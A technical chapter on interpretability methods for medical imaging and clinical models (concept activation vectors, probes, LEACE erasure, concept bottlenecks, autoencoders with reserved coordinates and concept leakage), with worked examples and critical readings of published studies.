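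Better evidence for the method comes from a test on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks with different shares of wrong captions, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people used heat maps to judge which concept was more important, they were right only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

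The score uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image can score 1. It also can't show differences between patients at the last hidden layer of most classifiers. There h_k(z) = w_k·z + b_k, so the gradient is w_k and the sensitivity is w_k·v_C for every image. The score for any one concept vector can therefore only be 0 or 1.

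### Regression concept vectors

Many clinical concepts are measurements, and collecting examples "with" and "without" nuclear size makes little sense. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, found the direction by regression instead. Given images with measured values c_j, least squares finds the vector v_C for which v_C·z_j best matches c_j. The sensitivity is again the derivative of the output along v_C. Their summary score is

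Br = R² × (μ̂ / σ̂)

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. R² lowers the score for a concept that the regression fits poorly. The team then divided all scores by the largest absolute value, so that they run from −1 to 1.

Their network classified small patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients as tumor or normal, with 92.4% accuracy. The concepts came from a standard grading system in which pathologists judge the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. The team measured average nuclear area, two properties of shape and three of texture on 300 patches of breast tissue with outlined nuclei. They then computed sensitivities on 300 other patches.

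Contrast within the nuclei pushed the output toward tumor (TCAV 0.75, Br 0.25). A texture measure called correlation, which is high when neighboring pixels are similar, pushed it toward normal tissue (TCAV 0.1, Br −1). The scores for nuclear area also differed from those for a random direction (p = 0.001 for both). The two shape measures had Br scores near zero. For one of them, the Euler coefficient, the p-value was 0.01 with TCAV but 1.0 with Br, so including R² in Br helped expose a badly fitted direction.

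Graziani and colleagues proposed Br partly because TCAV doesn't account for the size of the sensitivities, but Br doesn't measure size either. If every sensitivity were 100 times larger, μ̂/σ̂ would stay the same, so a small but consistent effect can still produce a high Br. The layers of this network contain far more than 300 numbers, so, as with the MRI transition matrix, a high R² on the training patches is no evidence that the network represents nuclear size. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of patches for computing R².

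### Random concepts and random labels

Even a random set of images yields a concept activation vector, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues train many vectors for each concept, typically 500, each against a different random set. They use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a meaningless direction. This filters out unstable vectors, but all the runs use the same concept examples. If every picture of an aneurysm came from one camera, the vector could represent the camera and still pass the test.

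Probes have a related problem. A flexible probe can learn a task by itself and get a high score from almost any detailed representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with a *control task*. The probes predicted the part of speech of English words from a language model's representations. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random label, the same one in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

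| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network is almost as good at memorizing random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe relied on the target property or on something else in the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how Hewitt and Liang built the control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single label in the control task, so the best model for the control is a pure memorizer, and the two accuracies measure quite different skills.

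In medicine, the equivalent of a repeated word is a patient with several recordings. We could give each patient a random label, train a probe on some of the patient's recordings, and test whether it predicts the label on the others. This would be a useful check on the heartbeat study by Kovalchuk and colleagues, where segments from the same patient probably went into both training and testing. If the data were split by patient, as in the chest X-ray study, no probe could predict the random labels better than chance.

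Researchers should also test their methods on data that contains nothing to find. *SHORTKIT-ML* did this with 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in medical image representations. Shortcuts are features that predict the answer for the wrong reason. Three of the methods falsely reported a shortcut every time.

### Removing a concept with LEACE

If a network uses a concept, removing the concept from z should change the output. The method introduced in *LEACE* (2023) removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the concept, while changing z as little as possible. Let μ be the mean of z, Σ its covariance matrix and s = Cov(z, c) the covariance of each number in z with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, s points from the average patient without it to the average patient with it. The least-squares probe has the direction w = Σ⁻¹s. For a single concept and an invertible Σ, the LEACE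 formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − s · [w·(z − μ)] / (w·s)

The formula uses the probe w to estimate how much of the concept a patient's representation contains, then subtracts that amount along s. The result no longer covaries with the concept:

Cov(r(z), c) = s − s · (w·s)/(w·s) = 0

Patients with and without the concept now have the same average representation. *LEACE* proves that this is true exactly when no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess. Deleting only the probe direction w would not generally make the averages equal, because w and s usually point in different directions.

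The guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute s and Σ, and it covers only linear predictors. A network with several layers after z could still recover the concept non-linearly, so *LEACE* also describes a procedure that removes the concept at every layer in turn.

After the removal, running the network's original output layers on r(z) tests whether that network uses the concept's direction. Training a new classifier on r(z) instead tests whether any linear classifier needs that direction, and the new classifier may find a substitute that the original network never used.

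### Correlated concepts

Patients with a large left ventricular volume tend to have a low ejection fraction. Suppose the two have a correlation of −0.7 and a network represents only the volume. A linear probe for ejection fraction would still reach an R² of 0.49, the square of the correlation. The probe's direction would be the volume direction with the sign reversed, so a test that moved patients' representations toward "higher ejection fraction" would instead reduce the ventricular volume they represent.

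Erasure can mislead even if z contains both variables separately. Let z = (V, F), where V is the volume and F the ejection fraction, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the network's output be V alone. To erase F, we have s = (−0.7, 1) and w = (0, 1), which gives

r(z) = (V + 0.7F, 0)

The output changes from V to V + 0.7F, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.51, even though the network doesn't use ejection fraction. The sensitivity test would do better here because moving along w leaves V unchanged. But with few training examples or a strong ridge penalty, the fitted direction tilts toward s, and the output would appear to respond to ejection fraction.

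Duan measured this kind of spillover in five ECG foundation models by changing a few of the 768 numbers in z to shift the predicted value of one ECG measurement. The typical change in predictions for unrelated families of measurements was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large as the intended change. Changing sparse features instead caused less spillover.

Doctors use chest tubes to drain air from around a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. Using LEACE to erase the tube concept from one foundation model's representations lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731.

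Much of this fall comes from the correlation between tubes and pneumothorax, although it looks like heavy reliance on tubes. Suppose a score measures only pneumothorax, with mean m₁ in images that show one and m₀ in the rest. Its mean is 0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀ for images with a tube and 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀ for images without, a difference of 0.77(m₁ − m₀). LEACE forces this difference to zero, which for a score that ignores tubes requires m₁ = m₀, so the score no longer differs on average between images with and without a pneumothorax.

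He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to compare images with the same diagnosis and remove only the differences between those with tubes and those without. The AUROC then fell only to 0.865, so about three quarters of the original loss disappeared. Ordinary LEACE had also left some information about the tubes, since a classifier could still detect them among images with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure.

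### What each result supports

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on new patients | z contains the concept or something correlated with it | This probe could not recover the concept from this layer; another layer or a non-linear probe might |
| Control task | High selectivity: memorization doesn't explain the probe's accuracy | Low selectivity: the accuracy may come from the probe, but z may still contain the concept |
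| TCAV or Br against random directions | Small moves along the direction tend to push the output one way | The effect has no consistent sign, or the direction is a poor estimate |
| Erasure with the original output layers | The output depends on the concept or on something correlated with it | The output doesn't depend on the concept's linear component |
| Erasure followed by retraining | Linear prediction of the outcome is worse without the concept's direction | A linear classifier can do without that direction, though the original network may use it |

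None of the positive results can separate a concept from its correlates without further work, such as comparing patients who share the same diagnosis.

### Patient race in chest X-ray models

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that deep networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. Their networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

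The team tried to explain this with known differences between groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The signal was also spread through the image, and in most cases a ninth of an X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks using heart ultrasound predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and that race prediction seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between the groups.

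These networks were trained to predict race, so their accuracy doesn't show that a disease classifier uses race. Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the features of a network trained to detect disease, and they warned that such networks might base diagnoses on it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed why predicting race from a network's features doesn't establish that the network uses race to detect disease. Suppose a disease network has two uncorrelated features, z₁ and z₂, with equal variance. Its disease score is z₁ − z₂, and z₁ + z₂ predicts race. A new output layer could predict race from these features, but moving them along the race direction (1, 1) would leave the disease score unchanged. Glocker and colleagues consider such a network potentially safe;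 the concern is a network in which the race and disease directions overlap.

One team trained disease classifiers on two public collections of chest X-rays and compared their true and false positive rates across racial groups. The groups also differed in age and health. In one collection, Black patients were younger, and 16% of their scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of those from White patients. Resampling the test data to balance such factors removed part of the gap in error rates. The team concluded that retraining the output layer can't by itself establish whether a classifier uses race.

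Later studies found demographic information in more models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* detected it in networks for X-rays, eye disease and skin disease, and argues that encoding it leads to performance gaps between groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found larger differences by sex and race in a foundation model's features than in those of a network trained only on one of the public collections. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe with three radiologists on 480 X-rays and reports that the model encodes more demographic information than the radiologists could detect. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* comes closer to testing whether a model uses an attribute, by checking whether performance is less equal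 when the attribute is more strongly encoded.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of removing each of their 24 attributes from z. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of z that it predicts linearly, trained a new linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and measured the fall in AUROC across six foundation models.

| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Mean fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
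|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the attribute that was easiest to decode lowered the classifiers' performance least. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs are signs of heart failure and also among the ten findings, so removing information about heart failure removes part of what the classifiers must detect. The heart failure result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers infer heart failure and then use it. Across all combinations of attribute and finding, the strength of their statistical association explained 50.6% of the variation in how much performance fell.

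The small effect for race is good evidence that these linear classifiers depend little on the linear race signal, but it doesn't rule out non-linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. Some of that information may come from the subtraction itself, which uses each patient's recorded attribute. He and colleagues found that a similar subtraction made chest tubes easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the result is no longer a function of z alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a non-linear removal method and random directions as a control. Race and sex again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect for heart failure.

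The experiment also used new classifiers on frozen foundation models, so it doesn't show whether a particular diagnostic product uses race. A small effect from removing race also doesn't mean that a model works equally well for everyone. Across nine models, the AUROC for findings differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the drop caused by removing race. Removing race together with the heart conditions correlated with it did not narrow the gap, which followed differences in how common the findings were in each group. A hospital has to measure a model's accuracy in each group to know whether it performs equally well for Black and White patients.

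## Training networks to carry named clinical variables

Probes and transition matrices can only recover what a trained network already represents. Researchers can make the translation more reliable by training the network on the clinical variables as well as the outcome. Some predict the outcome using only a short list of named variables. Others reserve part of the representation for those variables and leave the rest unconstrained.

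### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, g, converts the input x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the other part, f, computes the prediction from them:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training term that ties each unit to its concept. Once trained, the model needs only the input, not concept labels. Because the later layers receive only the concept scores, two patients with the same scores get the same prediction, whatever else their scans show.

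Let L_Y measure the error in the outcome and L_j the error in concept j. There are three ways to train the model:

- *Independent* training fits g to predict the concepts and separately fits f to predict the outcome from the concepts' true values.
- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g predicts.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j).

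The weight λ controls how closely the scores must follow the concepts. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network whose k units have no reliable meaning. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, g can shift a score away from its named concept if that improves the prediction, which is one cause of leakage.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which joint training gives the best predictions, independent training gives the most accurate concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. The first large medical test did not follow this pattern.

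### Grading knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The network predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease. The team merged the two lowest grades, leaving four, numbered 0 to 3. The ten concepts covered bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone, each on the inner and outer sides of the knee. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

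| Model | Error in the grade | Error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probes) |

The errors are root mean squared errors, in grades for the outcome and in standard deviations for the concepts. Sequential and joint training predicted the grade equally well, and both did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bottlenecks, which were trained on the concepts, predicted them much more accurately than linear probes fitted afterwards to the ordinary network. The concept errors correspond to an R² of about 0.72 for the bottlenecks and 0.54 for the best probes.

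The better grades probably come more from the extra labels than from the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts without requiring it to compute the grade from them. Its error was 0.425, so it achieved most of the best bottleneck's improvement over the ordinary network.

A calculation for a simple linear case shows why such labels help. Suppose x contains d numbers, the k concepts are linear functions of x plus noise with variance σ_C², and the outcome is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². With a large training set, Koh and colleagues proved that

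(excess error of an independent bottleneck) / (excess error of an ordinary model) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where the excess error is the part that more training data could remove. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or a tenth. Labels for a few cleanly measured concepts can therefore replace a lot of training data. In the knee experiment, a sequential bottleneck with about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network with all of it.

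Knee grading also suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. By definition, then, the ten concepts are nearly sufficient to predict the grade. They might not be enough to predict knee pain.

### Correcting concept values by hand

A strict bottleneck lets a clinician override one finding and see the effect on the prediction. Suppose f is linear and gives bone spurs a weight of 0.4. If the model scores the spurs as 2 but the radiologist sees that they are an artifact, she can set the score to 0, and the predicted grade falls by 0.8.

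Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the values recorded in the dataset. They first used separate validation data to rank the concepts by how much correcting each one helped. Correcting the top two reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger improvement than any choice of training method produced.

The training method affected how well corrections worked. After Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate because its f had been trained on true concept values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate after the corrections because its scores no longer matched the concepts closely enough for f to work properly with true values. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, and they could not explain why.

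No radiologist took part in the simulation, and the dataset may have made the corrections look more useful than they were. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists had recorded the concepts only for people who reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. The team entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the "true" values therefore came from the grade instead of the X-ray, so using them as corrections could reveal part of the answer.

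A correction also changes only the model's calculation. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score could then improve its prediction, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not treat the arthritis.

### Bottlenecks on frozen networks

Few medical datasets have a label for every concept and patient. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this requirement by adding the bottleneck to a network that is already trained:

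1. Collect images with and without each concept, which may come from a different dataset, and find the concept's activation vector v_i in the frozen representation z.
2. Score each training patient on each concept with s_i = z·v_i / ‖v_i‖².
3. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the outcome from the scores.

The scores and the final model are both linear, so together they form a linear classifier on z that can use only the directions v_i. If a team supplied as many linearly independent directions as z has dimensions, the bottleneck would not restrict the classifier.

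For skin lesions, the team used eight concepts that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil, and found each concept's direction from 50 pairs of images. A second version adds a residual r(z), a linear model on the full representation, to the bottleneck's output. The team fitted the residual last, with the bottleneck fixed, so that the residual captures only what the concepts miss.

| AUROC for malignant lesions | HAM10000 images | ISIC images |
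|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.963 | 0.821 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.947 | 0.736 |
| Bottleneck plus residual | 0.962 | 0.801 |

The bottleneck roughly matches the original model on HAM10000 but scores 0.085 lower on ISIC, a large drop, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as matching on both. The residual appears to recover most of that drop, but the standard error of 0.056 makes the size of the recovery uncertain.

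With the residual, part of every prediction bypasses the named concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed predictions the bottleneck got wrong, but they warn that the residual can dominate when the concept list is poor. A hospital using such a model should report how often the residual changes the diagnosis.

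### Concepts from language models

Language models can replace experts in proposing concepts and labeling images. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes several methods that get concept names from language models and connect them to images using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. For clinical signals, it also cites work that uses predefined statistical summaries as concepts. A program can compute these summaries, so they need no human labels.

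Moreau and colleagues demonstrate this on news articles with photographs. They asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet for concepts that would help distinguish the categories of news, then used other models to convert each concept, text and photograph into a vector. An article's label for a concept is the sum of two cosine similarities, one between the concept and the text and the other between the concept and the photograph, where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) for vectors u and v. The resulting joint bottleneck classified 98.1% of articles correctly, compared with 98.5% for a fine-tuned CLIP model without a bottleneck.

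Generated concept labels are less reliable in medicine. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP represents specialized concepts such as blue-whitish veils poorly. A bottleneck trained on generated labels can reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the patient, so researchers have to check its concept accuracy against labels from clinicians.

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* uses pretrained models for both steps of the bottleneck. A vision-language model scores a skin lesion on each clinical concept by cosine similarity, and a language model then gives a diagnosis from the scores. A dermatologist can read the scores, but checking how the language model got from them to a diagnosis is harder than checking a short list of weights.

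### Chest X-rays and discharge summaries in 2026

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built a bottleneck in which diseases cause findings. A network scores 11 concepts on the X-ray, such as opacities or an enlarged heart. A radiologist specified which of six diagnostic labels can produce each concept, and training adjusted the strengths of those links. The probability of concept k given a set of diseases is

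P(c_k = 1 | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) Π_j (1 − η_jk)

where the product covers the diseases present, η_jk is the chance that disease j produces the finding, and λ_k is the chance that it appears for some other reason. Suppose λ_k is 0.05 for opacities, pneumonia produces them with probability 0.6 and heart failure with probability 0.3. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73. Bayes' rule reverses the calculation to give the probability of each disease from the concept scores. With six labels there are at most 64 combinations, so the program can evaluate them all.

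The model reached a mean AUROC of 0.797. A version that learned its links without the radiologist's restrictions reached 0.763, and a decision tree on the same concept scores reached 0.736. An ordinary network with the same image architecture reached 0.683.

This ordering doesn't show that a bottleneck beats a good unrestricted network. Rafferty and colleagues extracted both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports by searching for phrases. Some pairs are close to synonyms, such as "unremarkable" and "no relevant finding", or "infection" and "pneumonia". The bottleneck was therefore trained with extra labels, some nearly equivalent to the diagnoses, while the ordinary network had only the diagnoses. An unrestricted network trained on both sets of labels, like the one in the knee study, would be a fairer comparison.

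A strict bottleneck did far worse on hospital records. *ShifaMind* (Sved and Lu, 2026) used discharge summaries from 113,918 admissions to predict a slightly modified list of the 50 most common diagnosis codes. Its strict 160-concept bottleneck reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over all codes) of 0.164, compared with 0.711 for the best unrestricted model.

Sved and Lu attribute the gap to the narrow layer, which limits how much information passes through and weakens the training signal. Missing concepts can't explain most of the gap, because the concept list and the predicted codes both include gout, asthma, depression and anxiety. A bottleneck that identified these concepts correctly should have predicted the matching codes well. The tested bottleneck's mean AUROC was only 0.699, which suggests that training largely failed, so the result is weak evidence of how much performance a well-trained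 bottleneck would lose.

ShifaMind scores 0.712, but it isn't a strict bottleneck, because its predicted codes don't depend on the concept scores that clinicians see. Each of its 160 named queries gathers information from the note. The model averages the results into a single list of 768 numbers, rescales that list and predicts the codes from it. A separate branch computes the concept scores, so if a doctor changed the score for sepsis from 0.9 to 0, every predicted code would stay the same.

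The named queries also contribute little to accuracy, since the model still reached 0.689 without them. In another test, Sved and Lu hid words related to a diagnosis, which lowered its predicted probability by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for other diagnoses in the same note. However, the concept list includes disease names, so an ordinary text classifier would probably react similarly.

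### Autoencoders with reserved coordinates

A *variational autoencoder* offers a less restrictive way to build clinical variables into a network. Its encoder describes each patient by a mean μ_d and a standard deviation σ_d for every coordinate d of the representation. Training draws z at random from these distributions, and a decoder rebuilds the input from z. To tie some of the coordinates to clinical variables, researchers add a prediction task that can use only those coordinates. The full loss is

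L = L_rebuild + β·KL + γ·L(y, ŷ) + Σ_k α_k·L(c_k, ĉ_k)

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. The second keeps the coordinates close to a standard normal distribution:

KL = ½ Σ_d (μ_d² + σ_d² − 1 − ln σ_d²)

The second term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Minimizing it packs the patients' encodings closely together, so points between them usually decode into plausible images. The third term trains a classifier to predict the outcome from all the coordinates. The last term trains a predictor for each clinical variable c_k using only the coordinates reserved for that variable. The remaining coordinates can hold anything else that helps rebuild the input or predict the outcome.

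### Predicting the response to cardiac resynchronization

*Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction* (Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to a pacemaker treatment that makes the heart contract in a more coordinated way. About 30% of the patients selected under current guidelines don't respond. One sign that a patient may respond is septal flash, a quick inward and outward movement of the wall between the ventricles early in each contraction.

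The study had 73 patients, of whom 47 responded. A cardiologist had found septal flash in 27 of the responders and 10 of the others. For each patient, the autoencoder received outlines of the heart at 25 moments in one heartbeat and described each moment with 128 coordinates. The septal flash classifier used only the first 64 coordinates, while the response classifier used all 128. The team first trained the autoencoder on 10,000 people from the UK Biobank, then continued training it on the patients and added the two classifiers one at a time.

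| Model | Balanced accuracy for response (%) | Balanced accuracy for septal flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and response classifier | 92.5 | – |
| With the decoder | 90.4 | – |
| With the decoder and septal flash | 86.4 | 80.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among responders and the accuracy among non-responders. Puyol-Antón and colleagues describe the full model's performance as similar to the baseline's (p = 0.06 for the difference). But the six-point loss corresponds to about five more misclassified patients. Even if the two models disagreed on only those five, an exact test would give p = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

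Septal flash also explains little of the model's accuracy. Predicting a response for exactly those patients in whom the cardiologist saw septal flash would be right for 27 of 47 responders and 16 of 26 non-responders, a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The model reaches 86%, so most of its advantage over chance must come from other information about the heart. That information could be in the free coordinates or in the reserved ones, since 64 numbers at each of 25 moments can easily encode more than one yes-or-no finding.

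The decoder could help identify that information. Researchers could start from one patient's coordinates, move z until the predicted class changes from non-responder to responder, and decode the points along the way. The decoded images would show which changes in the heart's shape and motion switch the prediction.

The abstract describes this kind of visualization, but the published figure is simpler. The team averaged the coordinates of all patients classified as having septal flash and decoded the average into a moving image. A cardiologist who reviewed it saw irregular septal motion that most likely indicated septal flash. The image is good evidence that the representation preserves this motion, but it doesn't show that the response classifier uses it. The paper has no matching image for patients without septal flash.

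### One coordinate per measurement

Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, give each clinical measurement a single coordinate. Their loss compares patients in pairs. For patients i and j with measurements a_i and a_j, the penalty on the reserved coordinate is

|tanh(10(z_i − z_j)) − sgn(a_i − a_j)|

where sgn is +1 if patient i has the larger measurement and −1 if patient j does. Suppose their ejection fractions are 60% and 30%. If their coordinates are 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty is only 0.04. If the coordinates are the other way round, it is 1.96. Training therefore puts patients in the right order along the coordinate but doesn't give it units, so reading it as a percentage requires a separate calibration.

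The team trained the model on heart MRI scans from 70 people, some healthy and some with a previous heart attack, and tested it on 30 others. The reserved coordinates scored 0.94 for predicting ejection fraction and 0.95 for wall thickness, out of a maximum of 1. The best single coordinates of an autoencoder without reserved coordinates scored 0.03 and 0.10. When the team increased the coordinate for left ventricular volume, the ventricle grew in the decoded images. Changing the coordinates for age, sex and smoking had no visible effect on the images.

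The high score for ejection fraction warrants caution because the network received only one still image per patient, which can't show how much the ventricle contracts. The coordinate probably reflects correlates of ejection fraction, such as the size of the ventricle or damage to its wall, so a patient with a large heart that still pumps well could get a misleading value.

### Naming a block of coordinates after a body system

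Researchers can also name reserved coordinates according to the diagnoses they are used to predict. In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided 32 coordinates of an ECG autoencoder into blocks called perfusion, structure and conduction. For example, the infarction classifier uses only the perfusion block, and the conduction disorder classifier uses only the conduction block. The team trained the blocks on diagnoses, without direct measurements of blood flow or muscle mass.

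On PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, removing the blocks and a penalty that keeps them uncorrelated lowered the AUROC by 0.017 and the macro-F1 by 0.113. But when Jia and colleagues assigned diagnoses to blocks arbitrarily, the AUROC stayed within 0.0034 of the clinical version and the macro-F1 was statistically no different. This suggests that using blocks improves accuracy even if they have no clinical meaning. A cardiologist can therefore trace a diagnosis of infarction to the block called perfusion but can't be sure that the block measures perfusion.

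### Omitted findings, labels and corrections

| | Labels needed | Findings missing from the list | What a clinician can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | Usually every concept for every training patient | Lost | Any concept score, and the prediction updates |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Example images for each concept, plus outcomes | Lost, unless there is a residual | Any concept score, but the residual doesn't change |
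| Autoencoder with reserved coordinates | Values of the reserved variables, sometimes for only some patients | Kept in free coordinates, without names | Often nothing directly |

The knee study shows how a strict bottleneck loses information. The dataset had 18 concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including bone cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays didn't show them. Keeping these rare concepts had made the predicted grades less accurate. A cyst can now affect the model's prediction only by changing the other ten scores. An autoencoder could encode the cyst in its free coordinates if that helped to rebuild the image, but a radiologist wouldn't know which coordinates to check.

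*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* identifies labeling as a substantial burden of conventional bottlenecks. Independent training can reduce this burden because f can be trained without images. One hospital's labeled X-rays could train g, and another's table of findings and outcomes could train f, provided both hospitals define the findings the same way.

Autoencoders can learn from patients with no clinical labels. In the resynchronization study, for example, the 10,000 people from the UK Biobank contributed only images. In *Semi-Supervised Generative Models for Disease Trajectories*, Trottet, Schürch and colleagues (2024) used a similar design for the records of 5,673 patients with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that damages the skin and internal organs. They reserved separate coordinates for the involvement of different organs. Labels such as "lung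 involvement" came from medical definitions applied to the patients' measurements and were often missing. The encoder uses only the measurements and background information such as age and medication, so it can assign coordinates to a new patient without these labels.

Autoencoders are harder to correct at the bedside than strict bottlenecks, which let a clinician correct any listed finding in clinical terms. In the resynchronization model, septal flash is a second output alongside the response, so a cardiologist who disagrees with it cannot update the predicted response by correcting it. In *Attri-VAE*, she could set a reserved coordinate to match a measured ejection fraction, but other coordinates may still contain information about the old value. In *TRACE*, she could switch off a whole block, but its numbers have no units, so there is no correct value to enter.

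## How concept scores carry more information than their names say

Concept scores in a concept bottleneck model can carry information about the outcome beyond the concepts they are named after. This is called *leakage*, and it can be heavy even when the model predicts every concept correctly. A clinician who corrects a finding assumes that its score describes only that finding, which training doesn't guarantee.

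### Two facts in one score

Suppose a bottleneck has one concept c, an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and predicts an outcome y, readmission within a year. Half of the patients have an enlarged heart, half are readmitted, and the two are independent. The X-ray also contains other signs that predict readmission, but none of them is on the concept list. The network produces these scores:

| Enlarged heart | Readmitted | Score ĉ |
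|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

A cut-off of 0.5 identifies the enlarged hearts without a single error. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, or between 0.8 and 0.9, gives away the outcome, so a small neural network after the bottleneck can predict every readmission. If H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the leakage is

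I(ĉ; y | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The model's predictions are accurate because the X-ray contains signs of a coming readmission, but the stated reason for them is false. A doctor would read that the model relied on heart size, which is unrelated to readmission in these patients.

A linear final step makes it harder to use the extra information in a concept score, but doesn't prevent it. With only the score ĉ, the best single cut-off predicts the outcome correctly for 75% of patients. If the bottleneck also contains a score c that tracks the same finding without the extra information, the linear formula y = 10ĉ − 7c − 1 recovers the outcome exactly.

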